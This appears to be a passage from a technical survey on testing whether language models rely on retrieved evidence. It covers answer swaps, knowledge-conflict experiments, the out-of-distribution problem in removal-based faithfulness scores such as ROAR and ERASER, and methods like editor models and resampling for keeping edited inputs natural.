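Longpre and colleagues used software to build their swaps. It selected questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organization or place, then replaced every occurrence of that answer in the passage with another answer of the same type from the same dataset. They also built a *type swap*, which uses an answer of a different type. For example, one replaced Saint Peter with the United Nations in a sentence about guarding the gates of heaven. An *alias swap* uses another name for the same thing, such as Simon Peter for Saint Peter, and should leave the meaning intact.

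Other edits change what the passage claims about the same names:

| Edit | In the Halden example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an entity | B gives Uppsala as her birthplace | "Uppsala" |
| Change a relation | B states that she studied in Lund | Declines |
| Negate | B states that she was not born in Lund | Declines, or rules out Lund |
| Delete one link | Remove B and keep A | Names the founder but not her birthplace |
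| Substitute a similar passage | Replace B with a passage on the birthplace of the museum's architect | Names the founder but not her birthplace |
| Paraphrase | B states that Lund was her birthplace | "Lund" |
| Insert irrelevant text | Add the museum's opening hours | "Lund" |

Only the first of these edits should produce a specific new answer. After the others that remove support, the model should decline to answer, but it might also decline because the input confuses it. Substituting a passage at least keeps the number of passages the same, and in Jain and Vedam's experiments it did about as much damage as removal. Substitution can also expose a particular error. If a model names the architect's birthplace, it has matched the topic but not the person.

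A tester can change a relation, number or scope in the evidence and predict the new answer if the rest of the text is made to fit the change. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* gives three examples. The first changes "Nila Voss founded Meridian Observatory" to "Nila Voss funded Meridian Observatory" and names Tomas Reed as the founder in the next sentence. In the second, three clinics opened in 2018 and two more in December 2019. Moving the later openings to January 2020 lowers the number open by the end of 2019 from five to three, although the passages still give the same numbers of clinics. The third changes the scope of a claim from "none of the six sensors passed" to "not all of the six sensors passed".

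Paraphrases and irrelevant insertions serve as control edits for a swap, because they change the text but not the support for the answer.

### From swapped names to rewritten passages

Longpre and colleagues trained T5, a family of language models from 2019 and 2020, to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They then swapped the answers in the passages and retested the models only on questions they had answered correctly from the originals. Models trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the new answer more than half the time, and they kept the old one up to 20% of the time. Models trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, kept the old answer up to 75% of the time. On questions similar to the training data, the memorization ratio rose from below 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

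These results don't show that large models generally ignore documents. Longpre and colleagues found that the memorization ratio was higher when the passages used in training were less relevant, which suggests the models had learned not to depend on them. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found much less memorization in a model trained to read several passages at once, below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA.

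Longpre and colleagues read 40 of the third answers given after same-type swaps. In 19 cases the model had produced an answer that was not in the passage, and in seven it had picked out an unrelated phrase. Another eight belonged in other categories because they were variants of the old or new answer that exact matching had missed, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros".

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute part of the models' failure to follow edited evidence to the edits themselves. Swapping one name had produced a passage in which London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." They then had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting false answers, for instance that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France and has the royal palace. The models accepted these coherent passages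 far more readily. But such a passage shares little with the one it replaces and may add persuasive details, such as the official government website cited in the Néma passage. If a model follows the new passage, this shows that it accepts a convincing document, but is only weak evidence that it had relied on the original.

### Instructions and prior knowledge in newer models

Whether a model follows an edit depends heavily on its instructions. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen systems by altering one statement so that it supported a wrong answer of the same type. They scored each system only on questions it had answered correctly without documents. A *strict* instruction required the system to treat the documents as the primary source of truth even when they appeared mistaken, while a *soft* one allowed it to override them with its own knowledge. The table gives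 the share of answers that followed the edit on TriviaQA, averaged over three positions of the answer in the passage.

| System | Strict instruction | Soft instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| All seven models used through an API | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four agents trained to search | 48.0% | 37.6% |

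The edited documents were identical under both instructions, so in many cases where a model kept its old answer under the soft instruction, it had read the new text but not relied on it. Testing how a deployed system behaves therefore requires keeping its normal instructions in every run. The rates also can't predict what happens on a question like the Halden one, because Zhou and colleagues chose questions the systems could already answer. On unfamiliar questions, a model has less prior knowledge that could override the text.

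The position of the altered answer also mattered. Across all fifteen systems under the strict instruction, 37.0% of answers followed the edit when it was near the end of the passage, compared with 31.4% near the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. An edit should therefore keep the answer in its original position.

### Edits that should change the answer and edits that should not

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* tested both kinds on two agents built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One agent was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was trained with *counterfactual replay*, in which the program returns to a saved decision, tries an alternative and compares the final scores. The experimenters wrote 300 pairs of original and edited texts for each of six edits, and ran eight separately trained copies of each agent on all of them. Neither agent saw the edits in training.

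| Edit | What the answer should do | Success, ordinary training | Success, counterfactual replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Stay | 85.58% | 92.21% |
| Irrelevant insertion | Stay | 91.04% | 93.83% |
| Deletion | Give way to "insufficient evidence", unless other evidence supports it | 63.46% | 74.83% |
| Relation | Change to match | 58.83% | 69.38% |
| Scope | Change to match | 50.58% | 62.25% |
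| Value | Change to match | 60.96% | 71.00% |

Replay training averaged 69.36% on the four edits that alter the evidence, about 23 points below its success rate on paraphrases. An agent that always repeated its original answer could do very well on the first two rows but would fail most of the others, so a high stability score means little by itself.

The lower scores reflect errors in reasoning and citation as well as reliance. When told that not all of the six sensors had passed, the replay agent answered that some had. This answer reflected the edit but didn't follow from the sentence, since all six may have failed. The scoring also required the agent to cite the changed statement, so a correct new answer with the wrong citation counted as a failure. To study reliance, a tester should record separately whether the answer changed, whether it matched the predicted answer and whether the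 citation was right.

### Groups of conflicting documents

Real collections often contain several documents on each side of a question, so the effect of altering one depends on the others. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 contested yes/no questions with an average of 9.2 web paragraphs each. Naphade had models answer 200 of the questions without documents, then gave them a growing number of documents that opposed their answers. These documents were either distinct or paraphrases of a single one.

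| Model | Answer flipped: distinct documents | Answer flipped: paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 (a smaller version) | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Naphade concludes that models mistake repetition for agreement. The figures may overstate the effect. The experiment allowed up to ten documents, but the average question has fewer than five on each side, so distinct documents could run out while paraphrases continued. With only one or two documents, distinct evidence worked better than paraphrases on Llama-3.1-70B.

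When the input already held one document on each side, the models needed more evidence to change their answers and did so much less often. Document order had a smaller effect, with Llama-3.1-70B 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document supporting that answer came first. Altering one of five agreeing documents therefore tests how a model handles conflicting documents, and an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that the model had ignored the altered one.

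Naphade also asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would affect its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model was right on only 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% for random guessing among nine documents. Redundancy probably explains some of the errors, because when several documents make the same point, tiny differences in probability decide which one counts as the most important.

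### When keeping the old answer is reasonable

Some edits give a model good reason to distrust the text. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a name, the models kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions from their training data. Following the edited text would have been worse, since it could mean answering "the United Nations" to a question about a year. The same problem arises when a substitute is of the right type but contradicts a well-known fact. Swaps are therefore better suited to questions that the model can't answer without documents, provided the new answer is also believable.

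The text around a swapped detail can reveal the edit. Suppose passage B originally describes the founder's birthplace as "Lund, a short train ride from Malmö". After Lund is swapped for Uppsala, the passage says Uppsala is a short train ride from Malmö, though the two are some 600 kilometres apart. The model may decline to answer because the passage looks altered. It may also infer from the mention of Malmö that the town must be Lund, and so keep its old answer because it relied on passage B. Changing the mention of Malmö as well solves this, but each further change makes it harder to tell which one affected the answer. Specialized editors can write more fluent versions.

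If a second copy of the fact remains after a swap, it can still support the original answer, as in a removal test, but it also conflicts with the altered text. Xie and colleagues found that models given one document supporting their initial answer and another contradicting it tended to keep that answer. The second copy may be worded differently. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, reviewers examined 120 correct HotpotQA answers for which the replay agent had cited evidence that differed from the official set. For 30 of them, the agent had found another complete chain of evidence, so deleting a link from the official chain would not have left those answers unsupported.

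*Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) edits medical case records one fact at a time. When it changes a fact, it also changes any other statement in the record that repeats the fact or would directly contradict the new version.

### Checking that the edit worked

The tester should check each edit before looking at the model's response to it:

1. *Compare the two texts.* The medical editing method requires each passage marked for change to match the record word for word and to occur only once, so the program can't alter the wrong place. It also rejects inserted text that reveals the correct diagnosis. After construction and checking, 626 of 636 records remained.
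2. *Search for what is left of the old answer.* The search should include other names for it and statements from which a reader could infer it.
3. *Check what the edited evidence supports.* A person or a separate model reads it with the question and should reach the predicted answer. Xie and colleagues used a model that judges whether a text entails an answer, and found it right on 99% of 200 hand-checked examples.
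4. *Check the starting point.* The model needs a stable answer before the edit. When Xie and colleagues showed eight models their own supporting statements, the models changed between 0.7% and 16.6% of their answers, depending on the model and dataset. Those questions were unsuitable for a swap.
5. *Ask the model to quote the edited passage.* This shows whether it can read the change.

Tests with human readers also need a baseline from unedited passages. When Longpre and colleagues asked people to mark the answer in a passage, the readers chose the expected answer in 82% of the swapped passages and 91% of the originals. About half of the apparent editing failures would therefore have occurred without any edit.

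The request for a quotation should come in a separate run, without the model's earlier answer. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) replaced or deleted the document after the model had answered. When the replacement document contained an irrelevant fact, the models always quoted the replacement. With the document deleted, Qwen3-32B reconstructed it from its own answer in 26.2% of cases.

Inspecting only the edits that a model failed to follow biases the result. Suppose it follows 60 of 100 edits, and the tester finds and discards ten faulty ones among the other 40. The success rate rises from 60% to 67%, but any faulty edits among the 60 successes still count. Whoever checks the edits should not know which ones the model followed.

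## Why unfamiliar inputs distort the scores

Even an edit that changes exactly what the tester intended can give the model an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike anything in its training data. If the model then loses confidence in its answer, it may have lost information it needed, or it may never have learned to handle text with pieces missing. The ERASER scores measure only how much the confidence changes, so they do not separate the two effects.

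The scores can be too high or too low, because some models lose confidence on any odd-looking text and others stay confident on meaningless text.

| Model's response to odd-looking text | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Loses confidence, whatever the edit removed | Looks better than it should | Looks worse than it should |
| Stays confident, whatever the edit removed | Looks worse than it should | Looks better than it should |

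### Retraining on the edited inputs

The best-known version of the argument comes from Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They studied image classifiers, which researchers tested by blanking out the pixels that an explanation ranked highest and measuring the loss of accuracy. Hooker and colleagues objected that machine learning assumes training and test data from the same distribution, and that images with blanked-out pixels break this assumption. Their alternative, *RemOve And Retrain* (ROAR), makes the edited images part of the training data:

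1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance, using the explanation method under test.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the edited training images and measure its accuracy on the edited test images.

A classifier retrained on images with blank patches learns that a blank patch carries no information, so any remaining loss of accuracy should reflect what the patch covered. Hooker and colleagues tested a standard classifier that had an accuracy of 76.68% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a classifier retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still in the images, but the original classifier could not use it in that form.

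Retraining takes a lot of computation. To compare 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image collections, Hooker and colleagues made 540 edited datasets and trained five networks for each combination of method, collection and share of pixels removed. Nobody could do the same for a large language model, because it would have to be trained from scratch for every selection method. ROAR also scores a method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether one particular answer relied on its evidence.

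A more basic problem is that ROAR no longer tests the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. That is reasonable, but if accuracy does not fall, the original model may still have relied on the removed inputs. In the Halden variant where passages A and C both name the founder, a model might rely entirely on A. A new model trained without A would learn to use C, and its accuracy would not fall.

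An experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows how far the original and retrained models can differ. They made an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this ranking look good, but with retraining it did not fall until 75% of the features were gone. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR, but their formula for the data allows another reading. All 16 features share the same random noise, which is much stronger than the signal, so a model fitted to all of them will use the 12 uninformative features to cancel the noise in the other four. The original model therefore relied on the 12 features that were removed, while the retrained model could learn to cancel the noise using only the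 remaining four.

Later work found that ROAR scores can also improve for irrelevant reasons. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed explanations without using the model or the data, so the processing could not add information about the model's decisions. It often raised the scores anyway, apparently because ROAR favours blurry explanations. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) attributes this finding to the work on ROAD, a later method. The same problem can occur with text. With the selector in Yu and colleagues' toy example, a retrained classifier could infer the label from where text was removed.

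### Confident answers to meaningless text

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) shows how unfamiliar inputs can make evidence look more sufficient than it is. Its method, *input reduction*, repeatedly deletes the least important word of a text for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. In one example, a model read a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. By the ERASER formula, "did" therefore has a sufficiency score of −0.13, which is better than the 0 that the full question would score.

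Feng and colleagues found that, on three tasks, the models typically kept their predictions with only one or two words left. People did much worse with the reduced inputs. On reading questions like the one about Tesla, their F1 score fell from 80.6 with the full question to 31.7 with the reduced one. When they judged whether one sentence followed from another, their accuracy on pairs labeled as entailment fell from 76.4% to 27.7%, which is worse than guessing at random among the three possible labels.

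Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Training rewards a model for high confidence in the right label on normal text, but doesn't teach it to have low confidence on nonsense. They tested this explanation by training the models further to give uncertain predictions on reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal text barely changed, but the average number of question words the reading model needed to keep its prediction rose from 2.27 to 4.97.

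Two features of the experiment make the effect look larger than it would be in an ordinary sufficiency test. Input reduction searches for words it can remove without changing the prediction, so it finds extreme cases. The experiment also shortened only the question, and the intact paragraph may have been enough for the model to make a good guess. A tester who keeps the question and cuts the documents would face a similar problem if the question alone made one answer seem likely.

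### Why the random seed matters

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that unfamiliar inputs are a problem but reject the usual reason, given by Hooker and colleagues, that they make the cause of a fall in performance ambiguous. Hase and colleagues reply that, for a single trained model, the cause is clear because the tester replaced part of the input and this changed the prediction. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would be a different model.

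This is right about the cause of the change, but it doesn't refute Hooker and colleagues' distinction. A single edit both removes evidence and makes the text odd. A control edit can make the text about equally odd without removing the evidence, which gives an idea of how much the oddness contributes. It therefore makes sense to ask how much each effect contributes in a single trained model, even if retraining is a poor way to find out.

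Hase and colleagues argue that people who read that a word was important expect this to reflect how the model learned to treat that word as evidence. They use Jacovi and Goldberg's term *socially misaligned* for an explanation that conveys something other than what people expect. A model's predictions on familiar inputs depend mainly on its training data. When inputs are unfamiliar, the model has no relevant data to learn from, so its predictions depend more on the random seed, which sets its starting weights and the order of its training examples, and on defaults built into its design and training settings.

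Their example uses the mask token, a placeholder that BERT reads in place of a hidden word. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary as positive or negative. To measure the importance of the only word in an input, a tester replaces it with the mask token and measures how much the prediction changes. Every score then depends on the model's prediction for the mask token alone, which is not in the dictionary. BERT saw mask tokens in its original training, where it had to guess the hidden word, but it never learned which sentiment to assign to one.

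The invented numbers below show what could happen with two copies of this classifier that differ only in their random seed.

| | Probability of "positive" for "gorgeous" | Probability of "positive" for the mask token | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Second copy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Both copies learned the same thing about "gorgeous", but the word looks important to one and almost irrelevant to the other.

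### Five ways to remove a token

The way a tester removes text partly determines how unfamiliar the edited input is. Hase and colleagues compared five removal methods on BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, training ten copies of each on two tasks. In SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in SST-2, it judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured the loss of accuracy. Since every method removed the same tokens, they attributed differences in accuracy to the form of the edit.

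| Method | What the model receives | Result without special training |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | The full text, but with attention to the removed tokens blocked | One of the two best methods |
| Mask token | A placeholder for each removed token | One of the two best methods |
| Deletion | A shorter text with the gaps closed | Up to 4.72 points behind the best method for RoBERTa on SST-2 |
| Zero vector | A row of zeros in place of each removed token's representation | Up to 10.45 points behind the best method for BERT on SST-2 |
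| Marginalizing | Several versions with the gaps filled by another model, whose predictions are averaged | Regularly more than 10 points behind the best method |

The last result is surprising, since filled-in text should look the most natural. Part of the gap may come from the set-up. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues drew ten random removals per text and took the majority prediction, but they used only one for filling in because it was so slow. When each removal takes out 80% of the tokens, about 89% of the tokens still appear in at least one of the ten versions.

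### Training on randomly reduced inputs

Changing the training helped much more than choosing a better removal method. In Hase and colleagues' *counterfactual training*, each batch contains every text twice, once in full and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, both with the same label. The model learns to treat gaps as missing information and to predict from the remaining tokens, as both tests assume. Accuracy on reduced inputs rose by as much as 22.9 points, and the differences between the removal methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on full texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

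The scores changed considerably. The table gives results, in percentage points, for random search, which tries many random selections and keeps the one with the best score.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: standard / counterfactual training (higher is better) | Sufficiency: standard / counterfactual training (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.36 / 84.63 | −1.54 / 15.38 |
| BoolQ | 55.78 / 31.62 | −0.58 / −2.51 |
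| Evidence Inference | 42.81 / 26.48 | −17.05 / −12.69 |
| FEVER | 32.47 / 18.84 | −1.51 / −1.24 |
| MultiRC | 35.29 / 22.19 | −7.42 / −5.97 |
| SST-2 | 56.11 / 48.98 | −0.91 / 2.70 |

Comprehensiveness got worse on every dataset, although the edited inputs were now more familiar. Hase and colleagues' explanation is that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a selection that pushes the model's confidence close to 1 or 0. A search with hundreds of attempts will find some removals that happen to cause a large swing, whether or not the removed text contains the evidence the model had learned to use. Once the model has learned to handle reduced text, its predictions are steadier and the search finds fewer of these chance swings. On this account, the standard models' higher scores came partly from such swings.

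The experiment does not rule out another explanation. A model that practises predicting labels from a small part of the text should learn to use several clues where one would have been enough. Removing any one selection would then affect it less because it actually relies less on that selection. The BoolQ results are compatible with this, since sufficiency improved slightly while comprehensiveness fell. The removal of a distortion may therefore not explain the whole 24-point fall on BoolQ.

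Counterfactual training also reversed the order of two methods' average comprehensiveness scores on BoolQ. Random search beat LIME by 55.78 to 52.02 with standard models, but lost by 31.62 to 36.25 after counterfactual training. The margins of error are about 3 to 4 points on each score, so neither lead is certain.

The approach has an advantage over ROAR for developers who train their own model, because they can deploy the same model they test and examine its individual answers. It doesn't help someone judging an existing model, because further training would create a different model. Hase and colleagues made this complaint about the usual argument. Basu and Chakraborty make a similar point about a later method that fine-tunes models on edited inputs. They argue that the method measures whether a model would be faithful if it understood such inputs, whereas an auditor needs to know whether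 it is faithful as deployed.

### Deleted words in large language models

Large language models are trained on far more varied text than the classifiers in these experiments, including search snippets, notes, broken sentences and pages that stop halfway. A text with missing words may therefore differ much less from their training data. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025), experimenters deleted words from programming tasks step by step. As long as the function names remained, models that did not reason before answering solved about as many tasks as before. When the names were hidden, performance declined gradually and collapsed only after at least 80% of the words were gone.

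This is good evidence that missing words don't automatically confuse a large model, but it also suggests that the models inferred the most likely task from very few clues. The same kind of inference could make a poor selection look sufficient, much like the one-word question in Feng and colleagues' experiment.

*Brittlebench* (2026) found that word-level edits such as typos and changed spacing, which usually leave the content of a prompt recoverable, lowered accuracy by several points even in the largest models it tested. Claude Opus 4.5 was about as sensitive to these edits as open-weight models.

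Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, come closest to separating lost information from other effects of an edit. They tested eight large language models on tasks that involve judging how two sentences are related, after removing all the nouns. Many answers shifted towards a single label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer to 52% of the items in the MNLI dataset with the full text and 87% without the nouns. Muse Glimmer 30B, an open model from Meta, gave the same answer to 96–99% of the items on three tasks.

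If removing nouns makes a model favour "neutral" regardless of the text, subtracting each answer's average score over all the items before choosing the highest-scoring answer cancels that preference. For GPT-4o on MNLI, this correction reduced the loss of accuracy from 28.2 to 20.9 points, so about a quarter of the original loss came from a general shift towards one answer. The remaining 20.9 points may not all be due to lost information, because the correction removes only a preference that is the same for every item.

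The shift affects sufficiency and comprehensiveness because both scores depend on the probability of the original answer. If missing nouns push a model towards "neutral", the nouns will appear unnecessary for an item it originally labelled "neutral" and very important for one it labelled "contradiction".

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also found evidence that a model that stays confident on a fragment may be using a clue it learned from data. In that case, its sufficiency score accurately reflects its reliance on a shortcut. With nouns removed, the systems that answered directly kept between 36% and 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset designed to be hard to solve by shortcuts. Many MNLI items contain giveaway words, such as "not" and "never" in contradictions, which remain when the nouns are removed. The pattern also appeared on 368 newly written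 items, which the models could not have memorized. Grok 4.7, the only system that reasoned before answering, kept similar shares on both datasets (43% and 38%), but it was tested on only 400 items per task.

The form of the edit also matters for large language models. Basu and Chakraborty tested the same selections by deleting the unselected tokens and by replacing them with tokens from other examples. For a small Llama 3.2 model judging sentence pairs, the selections beat 86.4% of random ones under deletion but only 42.6% under replacement. On long film reviews, most models showed the opposite pattern, with selections scoring higher under replacement. Each figure compares the selection with random ones edited in the same way, so a random baseline does not remove all the distortion. The Llama result is an extreme case, since the median gap between the two edits on short texts was 1.7 points.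 All the models tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

Hase and colleagues' advice to use mask tokens does not carry over to models that write text one token at a time. When Basu and Chakraborty used mask tokens on GPT-2, selections based on attention beat only 13% of random ones, compared with 60% when tokens were deleted instead. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) found in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* that a detector flagged at least 93% of masked inputs as out of distribution for an instruction-tuned Gemma model.

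### Omitted passages

Removing a whole passage makes the input less unusual than deleting words from one. The remaining sentences are complete, and a system that answers from retrieved documents often receives sets of passages of varying length and quality. If someone removes passage D from the Halden documents, the model reads four ordinary passages instead of five, and nothing in them shows that one is missing.

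The evidence on omitted passages is less direct than the evidence on deleted words, but it mostly supports this view. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models have trouble identifying which lines are missing from a text, especially when few are missing, so a small omission may not register as unusual. This doesn't show that omissions are harmless, because a missing line can change a model's answer even if the model can't identify it. Jain and Vedam's comparison of replacement with removal is more relevant, since it suggested that having fewer passages had little effect of its own.

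Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all the evidence from 1,519 yes/no questions on biomedicine. The six models they tested kept between 64% and 89% of their above-chance performance, probably because they already knew much of the material. However, they measured performance by AUC, which reflects how well a model's scores separate the "yes" questions from the "no" questions. AUC stays the same if a model shifts all its scores towards "no", so it can't detect the kind of collapse that occurred when the nouns were missing.

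Removing whole passages can still leave signs of editing. If passage B begins "She was born in Lund" and only passage A gives the woman's name, removing A leaves "She" with no referent. If the passages keep their original numbers, the list may jump from 1 to 3, and an instruction to compare "the five documents below" will no longer match the input. The sufficiency test is often more vulnerable to these problems than the comprehensiveness test, because keeping only the selection usually removes more text than removing the selection does. A single sentence taken from a long report may be as unfamiliar an input as a sentence with its nouns removed.

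Hase and colleagues' argument also applies here, because natural passages can still put a model in a situation its training did not cover. After B is removed, the Halden passages read normally but no longer answer the question. A model trained to decline in such cases will lose confidence in "Lund" because of what it learned in training. Without that training, whether the model declines, guesses or answers from memory may depend on the same defaults that determine how a classifier reads a mask token it was not trained on.

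## Keeping edited inputs familiar and correcting for the edit

A tester can deal with unfamiliar inputs by making the edited input look more like the text the model normally reads, or by measuring the effect of a control edit and subtracting it. Doing both is best, because no edit is perfectly natural. Anyone who can run a model can edit whole passages, write replacement text, vary the surrounding passages and add control edits. Hiding text inside the model requires access to its weights, and the remaining options involve training a model.

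### Repairing the text around the gap

The easiest remedy is to remove whole passages and fix any remaining wording that depended on them. The tester should make the same fixes in the original input, so that the two inputs differ only in their evidence. If passage B in the Halden example begins "She was born in Lund", the tester should replace "She" with the woman's name before the first run. The replacement should not be "The museum's founder", because B would then contain the information that A is meant to supply. Similarly, the tester should change an instruction to compare "the five documents below" to say "the documents below".

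If passages are labeled with short titles or random codes in every run, removing one doesn't require renumbering the citations or leave a visible gap in the numbering. The passage's blank lines and separators should be removed with it, since even a change in spacing can affect a model's answers.

These repairs make the test input slightly different from the one the deployed system receives. Before editing anything else, the tester should run the system on the original and repaired versions and check that the answers agree about as often as those from two runs on the same version.

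Another option is to tell the model that text may be missing. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) used a prompt warning that a paragraph might contain words marked "[REDACTED]" and allowing "unknown" as an answer. This gives the model a suitable response to missing information and makes refusals easy to count. It may also encourage the model to decline questions it would otherwise answer. The same instruction therefore has to appear in every run, and the results apply only under that instruction.

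### Writing replacement text with a second model

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used a second model, the *editor*, to replace evidence with fluent text. They trained the editor on sentences with 5% to 50% of the tokens hidden, each followed by its label and the original sentence, so it learned to fill gaps to fit a given label. To test an explanation of the first model's prediction, they hid the 10% of tokens the explanation ranked highest and had the editor fill them in to fit the first model's second most likely label. If the prediction didn't change, they hid another 10%, up to half the text. An explanation did better if they could change the prediction by hiding fewer tokens.

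They also tested whether the edited inputs were out-of-distribution for the model. They measured how improbable the model found each of 200 original film-review sentences and set a threshold at the 99th percentile, so that about 1% of unedited text would exceed it. The table shows how many edited sentences exceeded the threshold for each of three ways of choosing the tokens. It covers two versions of Gemma, a model with about 2 billion parameters. One had extra training on the classification task, and the other was the general instruction-tuned version.

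| Edit | Flagged by the fine-tuned model | Flagged by the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a Pythia editor | 0.4–1.3% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Rewriting by a GPT-J editor | 0.7–2.0% | 6.4–10.9% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Blocked attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| "Unknown word" token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |

For the instruction-tuned model, which is closer to the models people use today, only the rewritten sentences looked mostly normal. The results for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take them as a sign that fine-tuning makes a model more resilient to corrupted text. But they also cite work showing that fine-tuning reduces the general knowledge of language a model needs to detect such text, so the detector may have stopped working.

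Their comparison of rankings more directly supports using an editor. With the instruction-tuned model, explanation methods ranked similarly under all three editors, while the rankings from the other edits agreed poorly. The editors therefore give consistent results, but those results could still be wrong, because all three editors learned the same task in the same way.

An editor that aims for another label removes evidence but also adds evidence for a different answer. It may also find a shortcut that changes the prediction, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge. To test removal, the tester should instead ask the editor for a passage irrelevant to the question. In the Halden example, the editor could replace B with a passage of the same length about the founder's education, and the tester would check that it gives no clue to her birthplace. This requires one extra model call and one check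 per edit.

Later work no longer needs a specially trained editor. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* instructs a language model to change the paragraph so that it supports another answer, with as few edits as possible. Basu and Chakraborty use no editor and instead fill the gaps with stretches of text from other examples, after filtering out words that reveal a label. This keeps the length natural, but the borrowed text may not fit its surroundings.

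*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) compared substitution with blank removal in tests of explanations from recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Under both edits, the features that a model ranked higher tended to matter more, but stronger edits produced higher scores overall. A comparison between selections may therefore give the same result under a different edit, even when the scores change.

### Keeping the evidence and varying the rest

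*Resampling* avoids the large cut in length of an ordinary sufficiency test by replacing the unselected passages instead of removing them. The tester keeps the selected evidence, fills the other places with passages that could plausibly have been there, and averages over several sets of fillers:

resampled sufficiency = m(x) − (1/K) × Σ m(r, zₖ)

Here r is the selected evidence, zₖ is one set of fillers and K is the number of sets. Suppose the model gives "Lund" probabilities of 0.91, 0.88 and 0.85 when passages A and B are combined with three sets of fillers. The average is 0.88, so the score is 0.02, compared with 0.06 for A and B without fillers. Most of the original loss then came from the shorter input rather than the missing content of C, D and E.

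Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, apply the same idea to explanations written in free text. Their measure, SCSuff, stands for self-consistent sufficiency and has four steps:

1. The model answers an input.
2. The model explains its answer.
3. The same model uses the explanation to write alternative inputs that could have the same explanation.
4. The model answers each alternative, and the tester compares the distribution of these answers with that of the original answer.

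If the explanation contains everything that determined the answer, the answer should not change. Nguyen and colleagues found that language models' explanations were generally insufficient by this measure, even though the models had written the alternatives themselves. The scores correlated only weakly with model size and accuracy.

They also proved that if the model's output varies among inputs that share an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another. In the Halden example, A and B are sufficient if every filler is about the museum's opening hours, but they may be insufficient if some fillers claim that the founder was born in Malmö. Both results are correct, so a sufficiency score means little unless the tester reports where the fillers came from.

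This requirement also applies to passages, but the method of having the model write the alternatives does not. Nguyen and colleagues need a model for that step because a free-text explanation, unlike a selection of passages, doesn't specify which parts of the input must stay the same. A model that writes its own fillers might also include "Lund" in them, which would make A and B look better than they are. For a system that answers from retrieved documents, lower-ranked search results for the same question are a better source of fillers, though the tester still has to check them for the answer. The main drawback is that each question takes K model runs instead of one.

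### Blocking attention to the evidence

A tester with access to a model's weights can leave a passage in the input but block attention to it. This was one of the two best methods in Hase and colleagues' experiments on BERT, where every token can attend to every other. The method works differently in *decoder* models, where each token can attend only to earlier ones. Most current language models are of this type.

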